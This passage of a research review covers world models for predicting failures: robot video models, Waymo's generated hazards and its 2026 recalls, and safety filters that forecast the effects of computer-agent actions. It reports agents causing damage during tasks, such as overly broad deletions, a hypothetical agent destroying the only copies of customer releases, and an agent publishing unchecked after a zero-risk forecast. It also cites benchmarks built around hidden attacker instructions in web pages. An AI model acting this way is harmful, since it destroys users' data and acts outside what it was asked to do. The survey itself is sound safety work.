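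*PlayWorld* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its world model learned from a robot's unsupervised play rather than from demonstrations, and the failure types it predicted broadly matched the real ones. The researchers ran each policy 20 times in reality and 50 times in the model. A failure that happens 5% of the time has a 36% chance of never appearing in 20 real runs, so the comparison covers only common failures.

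Predictions may also get worse in the scenes that a hazard search creates. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a network that both predicts video and chooses actions. In familiar scenes, the network had correctly predicted 19 of 20 randomly chosen failures, including their outcomes. In altered scenes, 13 of 20 failures came from misinterpreting the scene, and in some of these the predicted video differed from what happened.

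### Steering towards the worst plausible outcome

A world model that can generate an accident may still not do so in a given video, because each video is only one of many possible futures. If a spill appears in 5% of the videos for some action, there is about a 60% chance that none of ten random videos will contain one.

Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, search for the bad outcome deliberately. (The lead author also led the work on UNISafe.) In a diffusion model, the starting noise determines the whole video once the opening images and the actions are fixed. Their program therefore generates a video, asks a vision-language model whether it shows, say, coffee beans spilling, and adjusts the noise to increase

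log p(yes) − log p(no).

The program repeats this 10 times for the robot arm. Without a restraint, the search finds noise that produces nonsensical video. The noise for the arm is 57,600 random numbers, whose squares nearly always add up to within about 1,000 of 57,600. The program penalises noise whose sum of squares is far from 57,600, or that has patterns random noise would not have. The penalty serves the same purpose as the plausibility term in Reddy and colleagues' search for informative trajectories.

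On 100 recorded failures of a real arm, the share the model predicted rose from 54% to 94%. Because all 100 cases were failures, this test could not reveal false alarms. In tests on a simulated car, though, the method rarely predicted failures that could not happen, as long as the penalty was in place. The real-arm videos are also reassuring, because steering made beans spill from an open bag but not from a closed one.

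Steering cannot make a model generate events it never learned. A driving model trained without any collisions could not generate one even when the program steered towards it. The robot arm's model had trained on about 150 recordings per task, including failures. The search therefore helps find failures the model can already generate, but does not improve the model's predictions.

Unlike the Veo team, Seo and colleagues also used the results to change the policy. They checked whether steering could make each of 40 successful demonstrations per task fail. The ones it could got a tenth of the normal weight in training, because their success had probably involved some luck. The policy's real-world success rate rose from 39% to 71%. Generating each video takes several minutes, so the method suits training and testing better than a safety filter that has to decide immediately.

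### Combining generated and real tests

People scored the Veo videos, which limits how many scenes a team can test. An automatic judge removes that limit, but as Wang and colleagues note, it is a second model whose errors also need checking. Zhang and colleagues had two vision-language models judge whether each task succeeded. The models agreed on 90% of videos, and when people checked a sample of those shared verdicts, they confirmed 97%. Spotting harm may be harder, because a robot can complete its task and still hurt someone.

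*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues that safety testing has to rely on large, imperfect offline tests, and that researchers need rigorous ways to combine these with a few real tests. The simplest way is to run some scenes both in generated video and in reality, and use the difference as a correction. Suppose the delivery robot falls down the stairs in 3% of 1,000 generated runs past a puddle. The engineers also run 50 of those scenes for real in a warehouse, with a painted line in place of the stairs. The robot crosses the line in three real runs, but in only one of the matching videos. This 4-point difference raises the estimate to 7%, with a standard error of about 3 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 50 real runs, so generating more video would hardly reduce it.

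Staging the real runs safely requires props. *HazardArena* (2026) used a soft mannequin as a baby, an unlit cigarette and an unplugged power strip, with a supervisor at an emergency stop. The Gemini Robotics team acknowledges that such props are never fully representative, and a policy might treat a rubber hand differently from a real one.

A staged test also measures only how often the robot fails once the hazard is present. If the puddle appears once in a million steps and the robot falls in 7% of encounters, it will fall about once in 14 million steps. Generated video and warehouse tests can provide the 7% estimate, but estimating how often the puddle appears requires records of the real building.

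## Waymo's generated rare events and its 2026 road failures

By February 2026, driverless taxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had covered nearly 200 million miles, giving it unusually good records of real driving. That month it announced a world model for generating events its cars had never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Over the next nine months, a flood swept away one of its cars, and California barred the cars from freeways because they kept driving into roadworks. Public sources don't show which hazards Waymo used the model to train on, so outsiders can't tell whether the model contributed to these failures. The recall reports do show that a car needs much more than practice with generated hazards.

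### A video model with a car's sensors

Waymo built its model on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Genie 3 turns a written description into a scene that a user can move through in real time (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025). It generates 24 frames a second, each based on the description, the previous frames and the user's latest movement. The user can also type in an event partway through, such as a change in the weather.

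Most driving simulators learn only from a company's own road recordings, which limits them to roughly what its cars have already met. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce what the sensors on its cars would record, which includes camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Engineers can control the result in three ways:

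- Driving inputs: they can replay a recorded drive with different actions, for example to find out whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it gave way.
- Scene layout: they can change the road and the traffic signals, and place other road users where they like.
- Text: they can change the time of day or the weather, or describe a whole new scene.

Waymo's generated rare events include snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a truck blocking the road, a lion, and a suburban cul-de-sac under stagnant flood water with furniture floating in it.

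The announcement shows these scenes but gives no figures for their accuracy. When the simulated car follows the route of a recorded drive, engineers can compare the generated sensor readings with the real ones. They can't do this when the car takes a different route, and they have no recording of the elephant. For a policy, the elephant's appearance matters less than whether it moves as a real one would when a car approaches. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list complex interactions between several independent agents as an unsolved problem for Genie 3, and say that inaccuracies tend to accumulate as a scene goes on. Controlled tests of other video models also give reason to doubt their physics. Waymo's further training may have reduced these problems, but the company has published no measurement of that.

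Waymo describes the model both as a way to prepare its driving system for rare events and as "a more rigorous safety benchmark". The second use resembles the Gemini Robotics team's tests of finished policies. When the model is used as a benchmark, a generated tornado changes how the cars drive only if engineers act on the test results.

### An earlier way to make crashes frequent

Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues had already found a way to make rare events frequent without generating video, which they published in *Nature* in 2023 as *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, describes the experiments in *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023). A real automated car drove on test tracks in Michigan while software surrounded it with virtual cars whose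 drivers had learned to make dangerous moves. Reinforcement learning trained these virtual drivers to test the car, much as Christiano proposed that an adversary should play the environment.

The virtual drivers faced the usual difficulty, because crashes are as rare for them as for anyone else. The solution was to train them only on safety-critical moments. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), which builds on the same idea, gives the steps:

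1. The program starts from critical situations and estimates, for each state, how likely a crash is if the virtual drivers behave as real people do.
2. It deletes every state where the estimate is zero and joins up the states that remain.
3. It passes the credit for a crash back along the shortened chain.

Suppose a crash comes 1,000 steps after the first risky move, and only 20 of those steps are critical. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first move receives 0.99^1000 of the credit on the full chain, or about 0.00004. If the chain is shortened to the critical steps, the first move receives 0.99^20, or about 0.82.

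Mcity reports that the method cut the miles needed for testing by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000. The speed-up in the *Nature* paper ranges from 1,000 to 100,000 times. Liu and Feng estimate that automated cars as safe as human drivers would average about 100 million miles between fatalities. If the factor of 10,000 applied to fatalities, a test would need about 10,000 miles for each one.

A simulated test full of bad drivers exaggerates the crash rate, but engineers can correct for this if they know how often real drivers make the same mistakes. If the virtual drivers run red lights 1,000 times as often as real ones, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. Traffic data can provide the real rate of red-light running. A typed request for an elephant doesn't include how often elephants appear on roads, so engineers cannot use the generated scene to estimate how much elephants add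 to the risk of a journey.

The older method has the opposite limitation. It makes familiar road users behave badly more often, and it will never produce an elephant.

Liu and Feng warn that training on crashes alone may not work, and their warning applies to both methods. A policy also has to see near misses that it escaped to compare the penalty for the wrong action with the reward for the right one. A library of generated disasters would therefore also need scenes that end safely.

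### Five recalls in a year

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect reports it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and recalls the vehicles. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so its recalls usually mean new software or new limits on where the cars may drive.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Stopped for a school bus, then set off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out | Software update |
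| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for a flooded lane on a faster road, but did not stop | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove at speed into closed freeway work zones | Software update and changes to operations |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | No freeway driving while it works on a remedy |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Responded wrongly to people directing traffic by hand | Software update |

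The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April, when an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. The flood swept it away, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, and nobody was hurt. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high.

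The June recall covered 13 events. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo writes that the cars gave too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" failed to recognise the work zone. The company paused freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and returned to the freeways on 25 June. The new software was meant to recognise work zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one.

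Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again that autumn, eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. None of these entries caused a collision. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active work zone on Route 101. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November as an "imminent hazard", and Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states as well. The Los Angeles Times (2026), in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, reports that this was the company's second freeway pause of the year.

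### Generating, recognising and ranking

The recall reports concern a car's ability to recognise a hazard on the road and to weigh it correctly against everything else it has to avoid. Both are separate from engineers' ability to generate the hazard in simulation.

In San Antonio the car recognised the water as at least a possible danger but drove on. Waymo does not say why. The system may have underestimated the depth or given too little weight to the chance that the road was impassable. Depth is hard to judge from a picture because muddy water looks much the same at ten centimetres as at a metre. A two-tonne car with an underside of eight square metres begins to float when the water stands about 25 centimetres above its floor, if little water gets in. A generated flood is useful practice for this decision only if the simulation gives the water a definite depth and current and moves the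 car accordingly. The cul-de-sac in Waymo's announcement contains stagnant water, which is a different problem from a current on a fast road.

The Phoenix events look more like recognition failures, since Waymo writes that the cars did not recognise the closure signs. Generated scenes could plausibly help, because engineers could take one recorded closure and move the signs, change the light or park a truck in front of the cones. The simulated physics would hardly need to be accurate.

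Because Waymo wrote "and/or", we can't tell how many of the Bay Area events were errors in ranking hazards. Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 100 to a collision and 1 to crossing a line of cones. A vehicle has stopped ahead. Braking in the lane has a 2% chance of a collision, for an expected penalty of 2, so the planner steers through the cones. It has recognised the cones and predicted both outcomes correctly, but it chooses wrongly because the penalty for crossing the cones is too low. If that penalty were 5, it would brake. Waymo's system is certainly more complicated, but any system that weighs hazards against each other can make this kind of error. The Road Runner agent that died on purpose also had a penalty that was too low.

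A world model can help set the penalty for entering a closed lane if its rollouts include what lies behind the cones, such as workers, parked machinery or a trench. If the generated work zones are mostly empty, a policy trained in them will learn to use closed lanes as if they were open.

*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, describes a collision that one of the November recalls followed. A car was following an officer's directions when something blocked its view of the officer. The car had recognised the officer, but it needed to keep acting on the directions once the officer was out of sight. Genie 3 can keep track of things that leave the picture for up to about a minute, so it could probably generate practice scenes of this kind. An older recall, mentioned in Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis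 Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026), dealt with wrong predictions of how a towed vehicle would move, a failure of the first of the four conditions, prediction.

Nothing in this record is evidence against the world model. The software on the road in April may never have been trained in it, or may have been trained only on other hazards. Training in the model may also have prevented accidents, which a recall report would not show. A useful test would recreate the 24 closed-lane entries in the model, 13 from the spring and 11 from the autumn, and run the software the cars were using at the time. If the simulated cars also drove into the closed lanes, the model could have revealed the fault in advance. If they stayed out, it would have given false reassurance.

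Most of Waymo's 2026 road failures involved ordinary hazards. Work zones are a daily feature of American freeways, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. The mistakes are rare because they require a particular arrangement of signs, cones and traffic. They are therefore a better target for the approach of Feng and colleagues, who concentrated on the few critical moments in familiar traffic, than for generated scenes of lions and tornadoes.

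Waymo's repairs also failed to carry over to new cases. CBS News, in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, reports that, according to the regulator, the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May. Federal investigators are also investigating whether Waymo's late 2025 update for school buses failed, because most of the violations they are examining happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. Any tests Waymo ran before releasing these updates did not stop the failures from recurring.

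### What the crash average covers

Waymo compared its cars with human drivers over 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injury and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the injury crash rates as 0.67 per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, those rates come to about 182 crashes for Waymo and 1,023 for human drivers.

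The difference is too large to be luck. An independent study also found that Waymo had a lower crash rate, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. These averages are the right figures for someone choosing between a Waymo and a human driver for a trip across town. None of the closed-lane entries injured anyone.

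The averages are much less informative about rare events. The 82% figure excludes events that cause no injury. The car in San Antonio was empty when floodwater swept it away, so it did not affect the injury figures, and neither did the cars that drove through work zones without hitting anybody. If one of those cars had hit a road worker, the rate would have risen by less than 0.004 per million miles.

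Even a rare event that causes injuries barely changes the average. If a situation came up once in 50 million miles and the cars crashed in half of the cases, it would add about 2.7 crashes over 271 million miles. That is 0.01 per million miles on top of a rate of 0.67, and the reduction would still round to 82%. Waymo's fleet now drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so it would meet the situation about four times a year, and more often as the fleet grows.

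The comparison also leaves out freeways, where most of the 2026 failures happened. On its safety data page, Waymo compares its cars with human crash rates on surface streets, and a good result there is weak evidence about how the cars handle closed lanes on Route 101.

Part of Waymo's advantage over human drivers may come from avoiding dangerous conditions. Waymo now sensibly keeps its cars off faster roads when flooding is likely, but people still drive there. If the human figures include those trips, the comparison favors Waymo partly because its cars avoided the same conditions.

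Averages can also mislead because the cars share their software. If seven human drivers reach the same badly marked lane closure, each decides separately, and most will probably get it right. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars made the same kind of mistake. The usual margins of error assume that events are independent, so they are too narrow for failures that happen in groups.

California's condition for lifting the ban avoids most of these problems because the regulator wants evidence specifically about work zones and emergency vehicles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in every 1,000 closed lanes they pass, Waymo would need about 3,000 passes with no entries, or more if many of those passes were at the same few sites. Waymo says it is continuing freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel, and work zones are common enough for it to collect that evidence on real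 roads. Tornadoes are too rare for this, so Waymo depends on generated ones, whose accuracy it has not yet published.

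## Language models that predict the consequences of computer actions

On a computer, the next state is mostly text, such as a new page, a list of files or an error message. Language models have trained on a lot of text about what software does. Many now work as agents that click, type and run commands for people, and the same kind of model can serve as a world model, which takes the current screen and a proposed action and describes the likely result in words. The agent compares the descriptions for different actions before it acts.

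Predicting consequences matters most for actions that nobody can undo. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) calls an action compensable if a known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent state at a limited, predictable cost. Cancelling a mistaken order might qualify. An action is irreversible if it discloses information, destroys data beyond recovery or has some other effect that nobody can take back or compensate for. The paper proposes requiring an agent to get explicit permission for irreversible actions.

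### Simulating a click before making it

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for using language models to predict the results of web actions, with a system called WebDreamer. A reactive web agent chooses each click from the current page alone, while a tree-search agent actually tries several paths and goes back when one fails. Tree search works on test copies of websites, which researchers can reset, but going back on a live shop does not cancel an order.

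WebDreamer tries the paths in imagination:

1. GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI, proposes several actions for the current page and discards the irrelevant ones.
2. For each remaining action, the model describes how the page would change.
3. It rates each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the program averages several ratings.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest average and starts again from the real new page.

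On 233 tasks in copies of three websites, the reactive agent succeeded on 17.6% and WebDreamer on 23.6%. Tree search succeeded on 26.2% but took about four times as long as WebDreamer. On live websites, WebDreamer raised success from 26% to 37% on one set of 100 tasks and from 20% to 25%, a gain of five tasks, on another set of 104.

Much of the improvement came from the simulation. When Gu and colleagues removed it and had the model rate the actions directly, the agent did only slightly better than the reactive one. Simulating one step ahead also worked best. In longer rollouts, the model proposed follow-up actions that the predicted page did not offer, so the rollouts from different first clicks all began to look successful and the agent could no longer tell them apart.

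None of these figures measure safety. A click that finishes the task and also deletes a shared file would score 1. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) makes the same criticism of agent benchmarks in general, because an agent can reach its goal through an unsafe shortcut.

### Predicting harm as well as progress

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety filter based on this kind of prediction. In its motivating example, an agent changes the computer's main Python version to get a project running. The project then works, but other programs that depend on the old version break, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system. A filter that judges only the current screen would miss this harm because the change looks like a reasonable upgrade.

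SafePred gives a language model the screen as text, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of safety rules. The model predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect, such as an obstacle or an irreversible change, and lists any rules the action would break. If the resulting risk score is too high, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

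Chen and colleagues made the long-term prediction a single summary rather than an imagined rollout, because predicted screens drift away from real ones and an attacker can change a page at any moment.

The SafePred filter was tested on 100 tasks from OS-Harm, a benchmark of work in desktop programs, and on 84 tasks from WASP, in which attackers hide instructions in web pages. The OS-Harm tasks came from two of its categories, hidden instructions from attackers and misbehaviour by the agent itself. HarmonyGuard, a reactive filter, used the same language model as SafePred.

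| Filter | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

Looking ahead should help most in the 44 OS-Harm tasks that Chen and colleagues classed as long-term risks. The agent with no filter and HarmonyGuard's agent each followed the rules in 41 of these tasks, while SafePred's agent followed them in all 44. A difference of three tasks is little evidence of better safety. HarmonyGuard's agent completed 3 of the tasks and SafePred's about 11, but the agent with no filter completed 10. (The paper gives SafePred a 35% success rate on these tasks, the same as its overall rate, but its other results imply 25%.) Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly cover immediate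 violations.

SafePred did much worse when a rival team tested it on four other benchmarks in *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), detecting between 15% and 38% of unsafe runs. On the benchmark for gradually accumulating risk, it also raised false alarms in 44% of safe runs. These results are not directly comparable with SafePred's own, because the benchmarks differ from the desktop and web tasks in its tests and the measure counts detected runs rather than what the agent finally does. But they suggest that the 99% figure won't carry over to other settings.

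The same paper contains a cleaner test of whether prediction helps. DreamGuard is a small network that keeps a running summary of what the agent has done, predicts the next summary and scores its risk. When Lin and colleagues made it score the current summary instead, it detected about as many unsafe runs (76%, down from 77%), but false alarms rose from 10% to 25%, so prediction mainly prevented needless interruptions.

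Needless interruptions can make an agent less useful. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for phone agents that checks the instruction and then, before each tap, predicts in words what the next screen will show. Judging from the paper's combined scores on 250 tasks, an agent running on GPT-5.1 carried out about 37% of risky tasks without the filter and 13% with it. The share of harmless tasks it completed fell from 92% to 65%.

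### An agent asked to free disk space

Agents often cause damage even when no one is attacking them. In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in realistic software projects. Even the best model committed harmful violations in more than 54% of runs. Some tasks contain a reasonable request that can be carried out in several ways, including risky ones such as an overly broad deletion.

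Suppose someone asks an agent to free 40 gigabytes on a company server. The agent finds a download cache, some old logs and a folder called "old-builds", and its world model predicts the result of four actions.

| Action | Predicted result | Real result |
|---|---|---|
| Empty the cache | Frees 8 GB; programs download the files again when needed | As predicted |
| Delete logs older than a month | Frees 25 GB; the next audit cannot trace who changed what | As predicted |
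| Delete everything in "old-builds" | Frees 45 GB; the company can rebuild the files from source code | Frees 45 GB; destroys the only copies of versions sent to customers |
| Move everything in "old-builds" to an archive disk | Frees 45 GB; takes ten minutes longer | Frees 45 GB; customers' downloads fail until someone moves the files back |

The folder is a symbolic link, a pointer that makes a folder stored elsewhere appear under another name. It points to the company's release archive but looks like any other folder in a plain listing.

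A reactive filter might allow both large deletions, since the user asked for space and the names suggest clutter. Nothing on the screen shows that deleting the logs would do harm, but an accurate prediction does. For "old-builds", the world model wrongly predicts that the company can rebuild the files, so no safety rule about unique data applies, the risk score stays low, and the agent chooses to delete the files because that is faster than moving them.

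Comparing the prediction with the outcome would not reveal the mistake either. The server reports 45 gigabytes of free space, as predicted, and nobody notices the loss until a customer asks for an old version.

The error comes from information that was not on the screen. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that calls to software tools change state that an agent cannot observe directly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to predict the exact output of terminal commands, given an initial snapshot of the machine. A snapshot that recorded the link could correct the prediction about "old-builds", but it would not show whether another machine held a second copy.

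The agent can look up some consequences instead of predicting them. For example, it can run one harmless command to see where the link leads, whereas the delivery robot cannot test a wet floor without driving on it. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) similarly recommends building the known effects of actions into a world model rather than having the model learn them.

When doubt remains, the agent should prefer a reversible action. Suppose the world model is right about folders like this 98% of the time, and losing the releases would set the project back by 200 hours of work. Deleting the folder then has an expected loss of four hours, while moving it takes ten extra minutes. The world model also failed to predict that the move would break downloads, but that mistake is easy to repair.

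### Whether agents use the forecasts

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) is the newest comparison, and comes from a different team than *Beyond the Happy Path*. It tested agents without forecasts, with forecasts they could request and ignore, and with a filter that blocked any action with a risky forecast until the agent proposed an acceptable one. The same language model normally served as both agent and world model. The table shows scores out of 100 on HarnessAudit, a benchmark of digital work with limits on access and information sharing.

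| Agent | Safety, no forecast | Safety, optional forecast | Safety, enforced forecast | Completion, no forecast | Completion, enforced forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Optional forecasts made no consistent difference, and the agents requested them in only 25% to 47% of tasks. Enforcement improved safety for all four agents, but two of them completed noticeably less work, and the average task required processing 6.3 times as much text. On a second benchmark, of simulated household tasks, enforcement raised the share of tasks completed safely for only one of the four. Three runs of the Qwen agent without forecasts scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8, so small differences in score mean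 little.

Zhao and colleagues then altered the forecasts for the Qwen agent. When they kept the block but replaced its explanation with unrelated text, safety rose from 85.1 to 88.6 and completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The safety apparently came from the block, while the explanation helped the agent find another way to finish the task.

They also replaced the model's predictions with actual outcomes by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. Safety was 84.7, no better than with the model's own predictions. Knowing exactly what the next action would do did not stop the agent from breaking rules later. A more accurate one-step world model would probably not have made this agent much safer.

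Forecasts can also do harm by reassuring the agent. In one recorded run, an agent treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and published its material without further checks. In the disk example, such a forecast might lead an agent to skip inspecting the link.

### What language models add, and what they may share

Of the four conditions for protection, language models have the clearest advantage in recognition. They have trained on manuals, security advisories and accounts of accidents, so they can learn about dangers without an agent having to cause them. Yu and colleagues had few recordings of dangerous phone use, so they had a language model write 10 safe and 10 unsafe examples for each of 100 popular apps. On 204 recorded phone runs, half of them unsafe, their model detected 79% of the unsafe ones. A model trained from the same base only to predict phone screens detected 51%, so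 learning to predict screens did not by itself teach it to recognise danger.

Yu and colleagues' model correctly answered 76% of yes-or-no questions about the next phone screen, compared with 83% for people and about 50% for guessing. An unfamiliar company server, with its own links and scripts, is probably harder to predict than a popular app.

How far ahead a model must predict depends on the kind of harm. One click can send a message or delete a folder, so predicting a single step is often enough to anticipate the danger. For delayed harm, Zhao and colleagues tested predictions up to six actions ahead, and several models missed many more risky actions after the first step. Their overall accuracy could still be high because most actions are safe.

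An agent can usually stop and ask before it deletes anything, so it usually has a safe action available. The plasma controller at DIII-D had no such option. An agent halfway through moving a database may not have one either, since stopping there could leave the data unusable.

Using one model as both agent and world model adds the risk that both make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action in 5% of tasks and its world model misses 10% of harmful actions. If the errors are independent, harm occurs in 0.5% of tasks. If they come from the same false assumption, such as that old builds are always disposable, the world model will miss nearly every harmful action and the rate will stay close to 5%.

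A different model might not make the same mistakes as the agent, but the available evidence doesn't show a benefit from switching. With the Qwen agent, enforced forecasts from Qwen itself raised the safety score by 8.3 points, compared with 2.7 for Gemini's forecasts and 3.7 for DeepSeek's. Gemini and DeepSeek may simply have been less strict or less accurate on these tasks. A direct test would count how often the agent and its world model miss the same danger.
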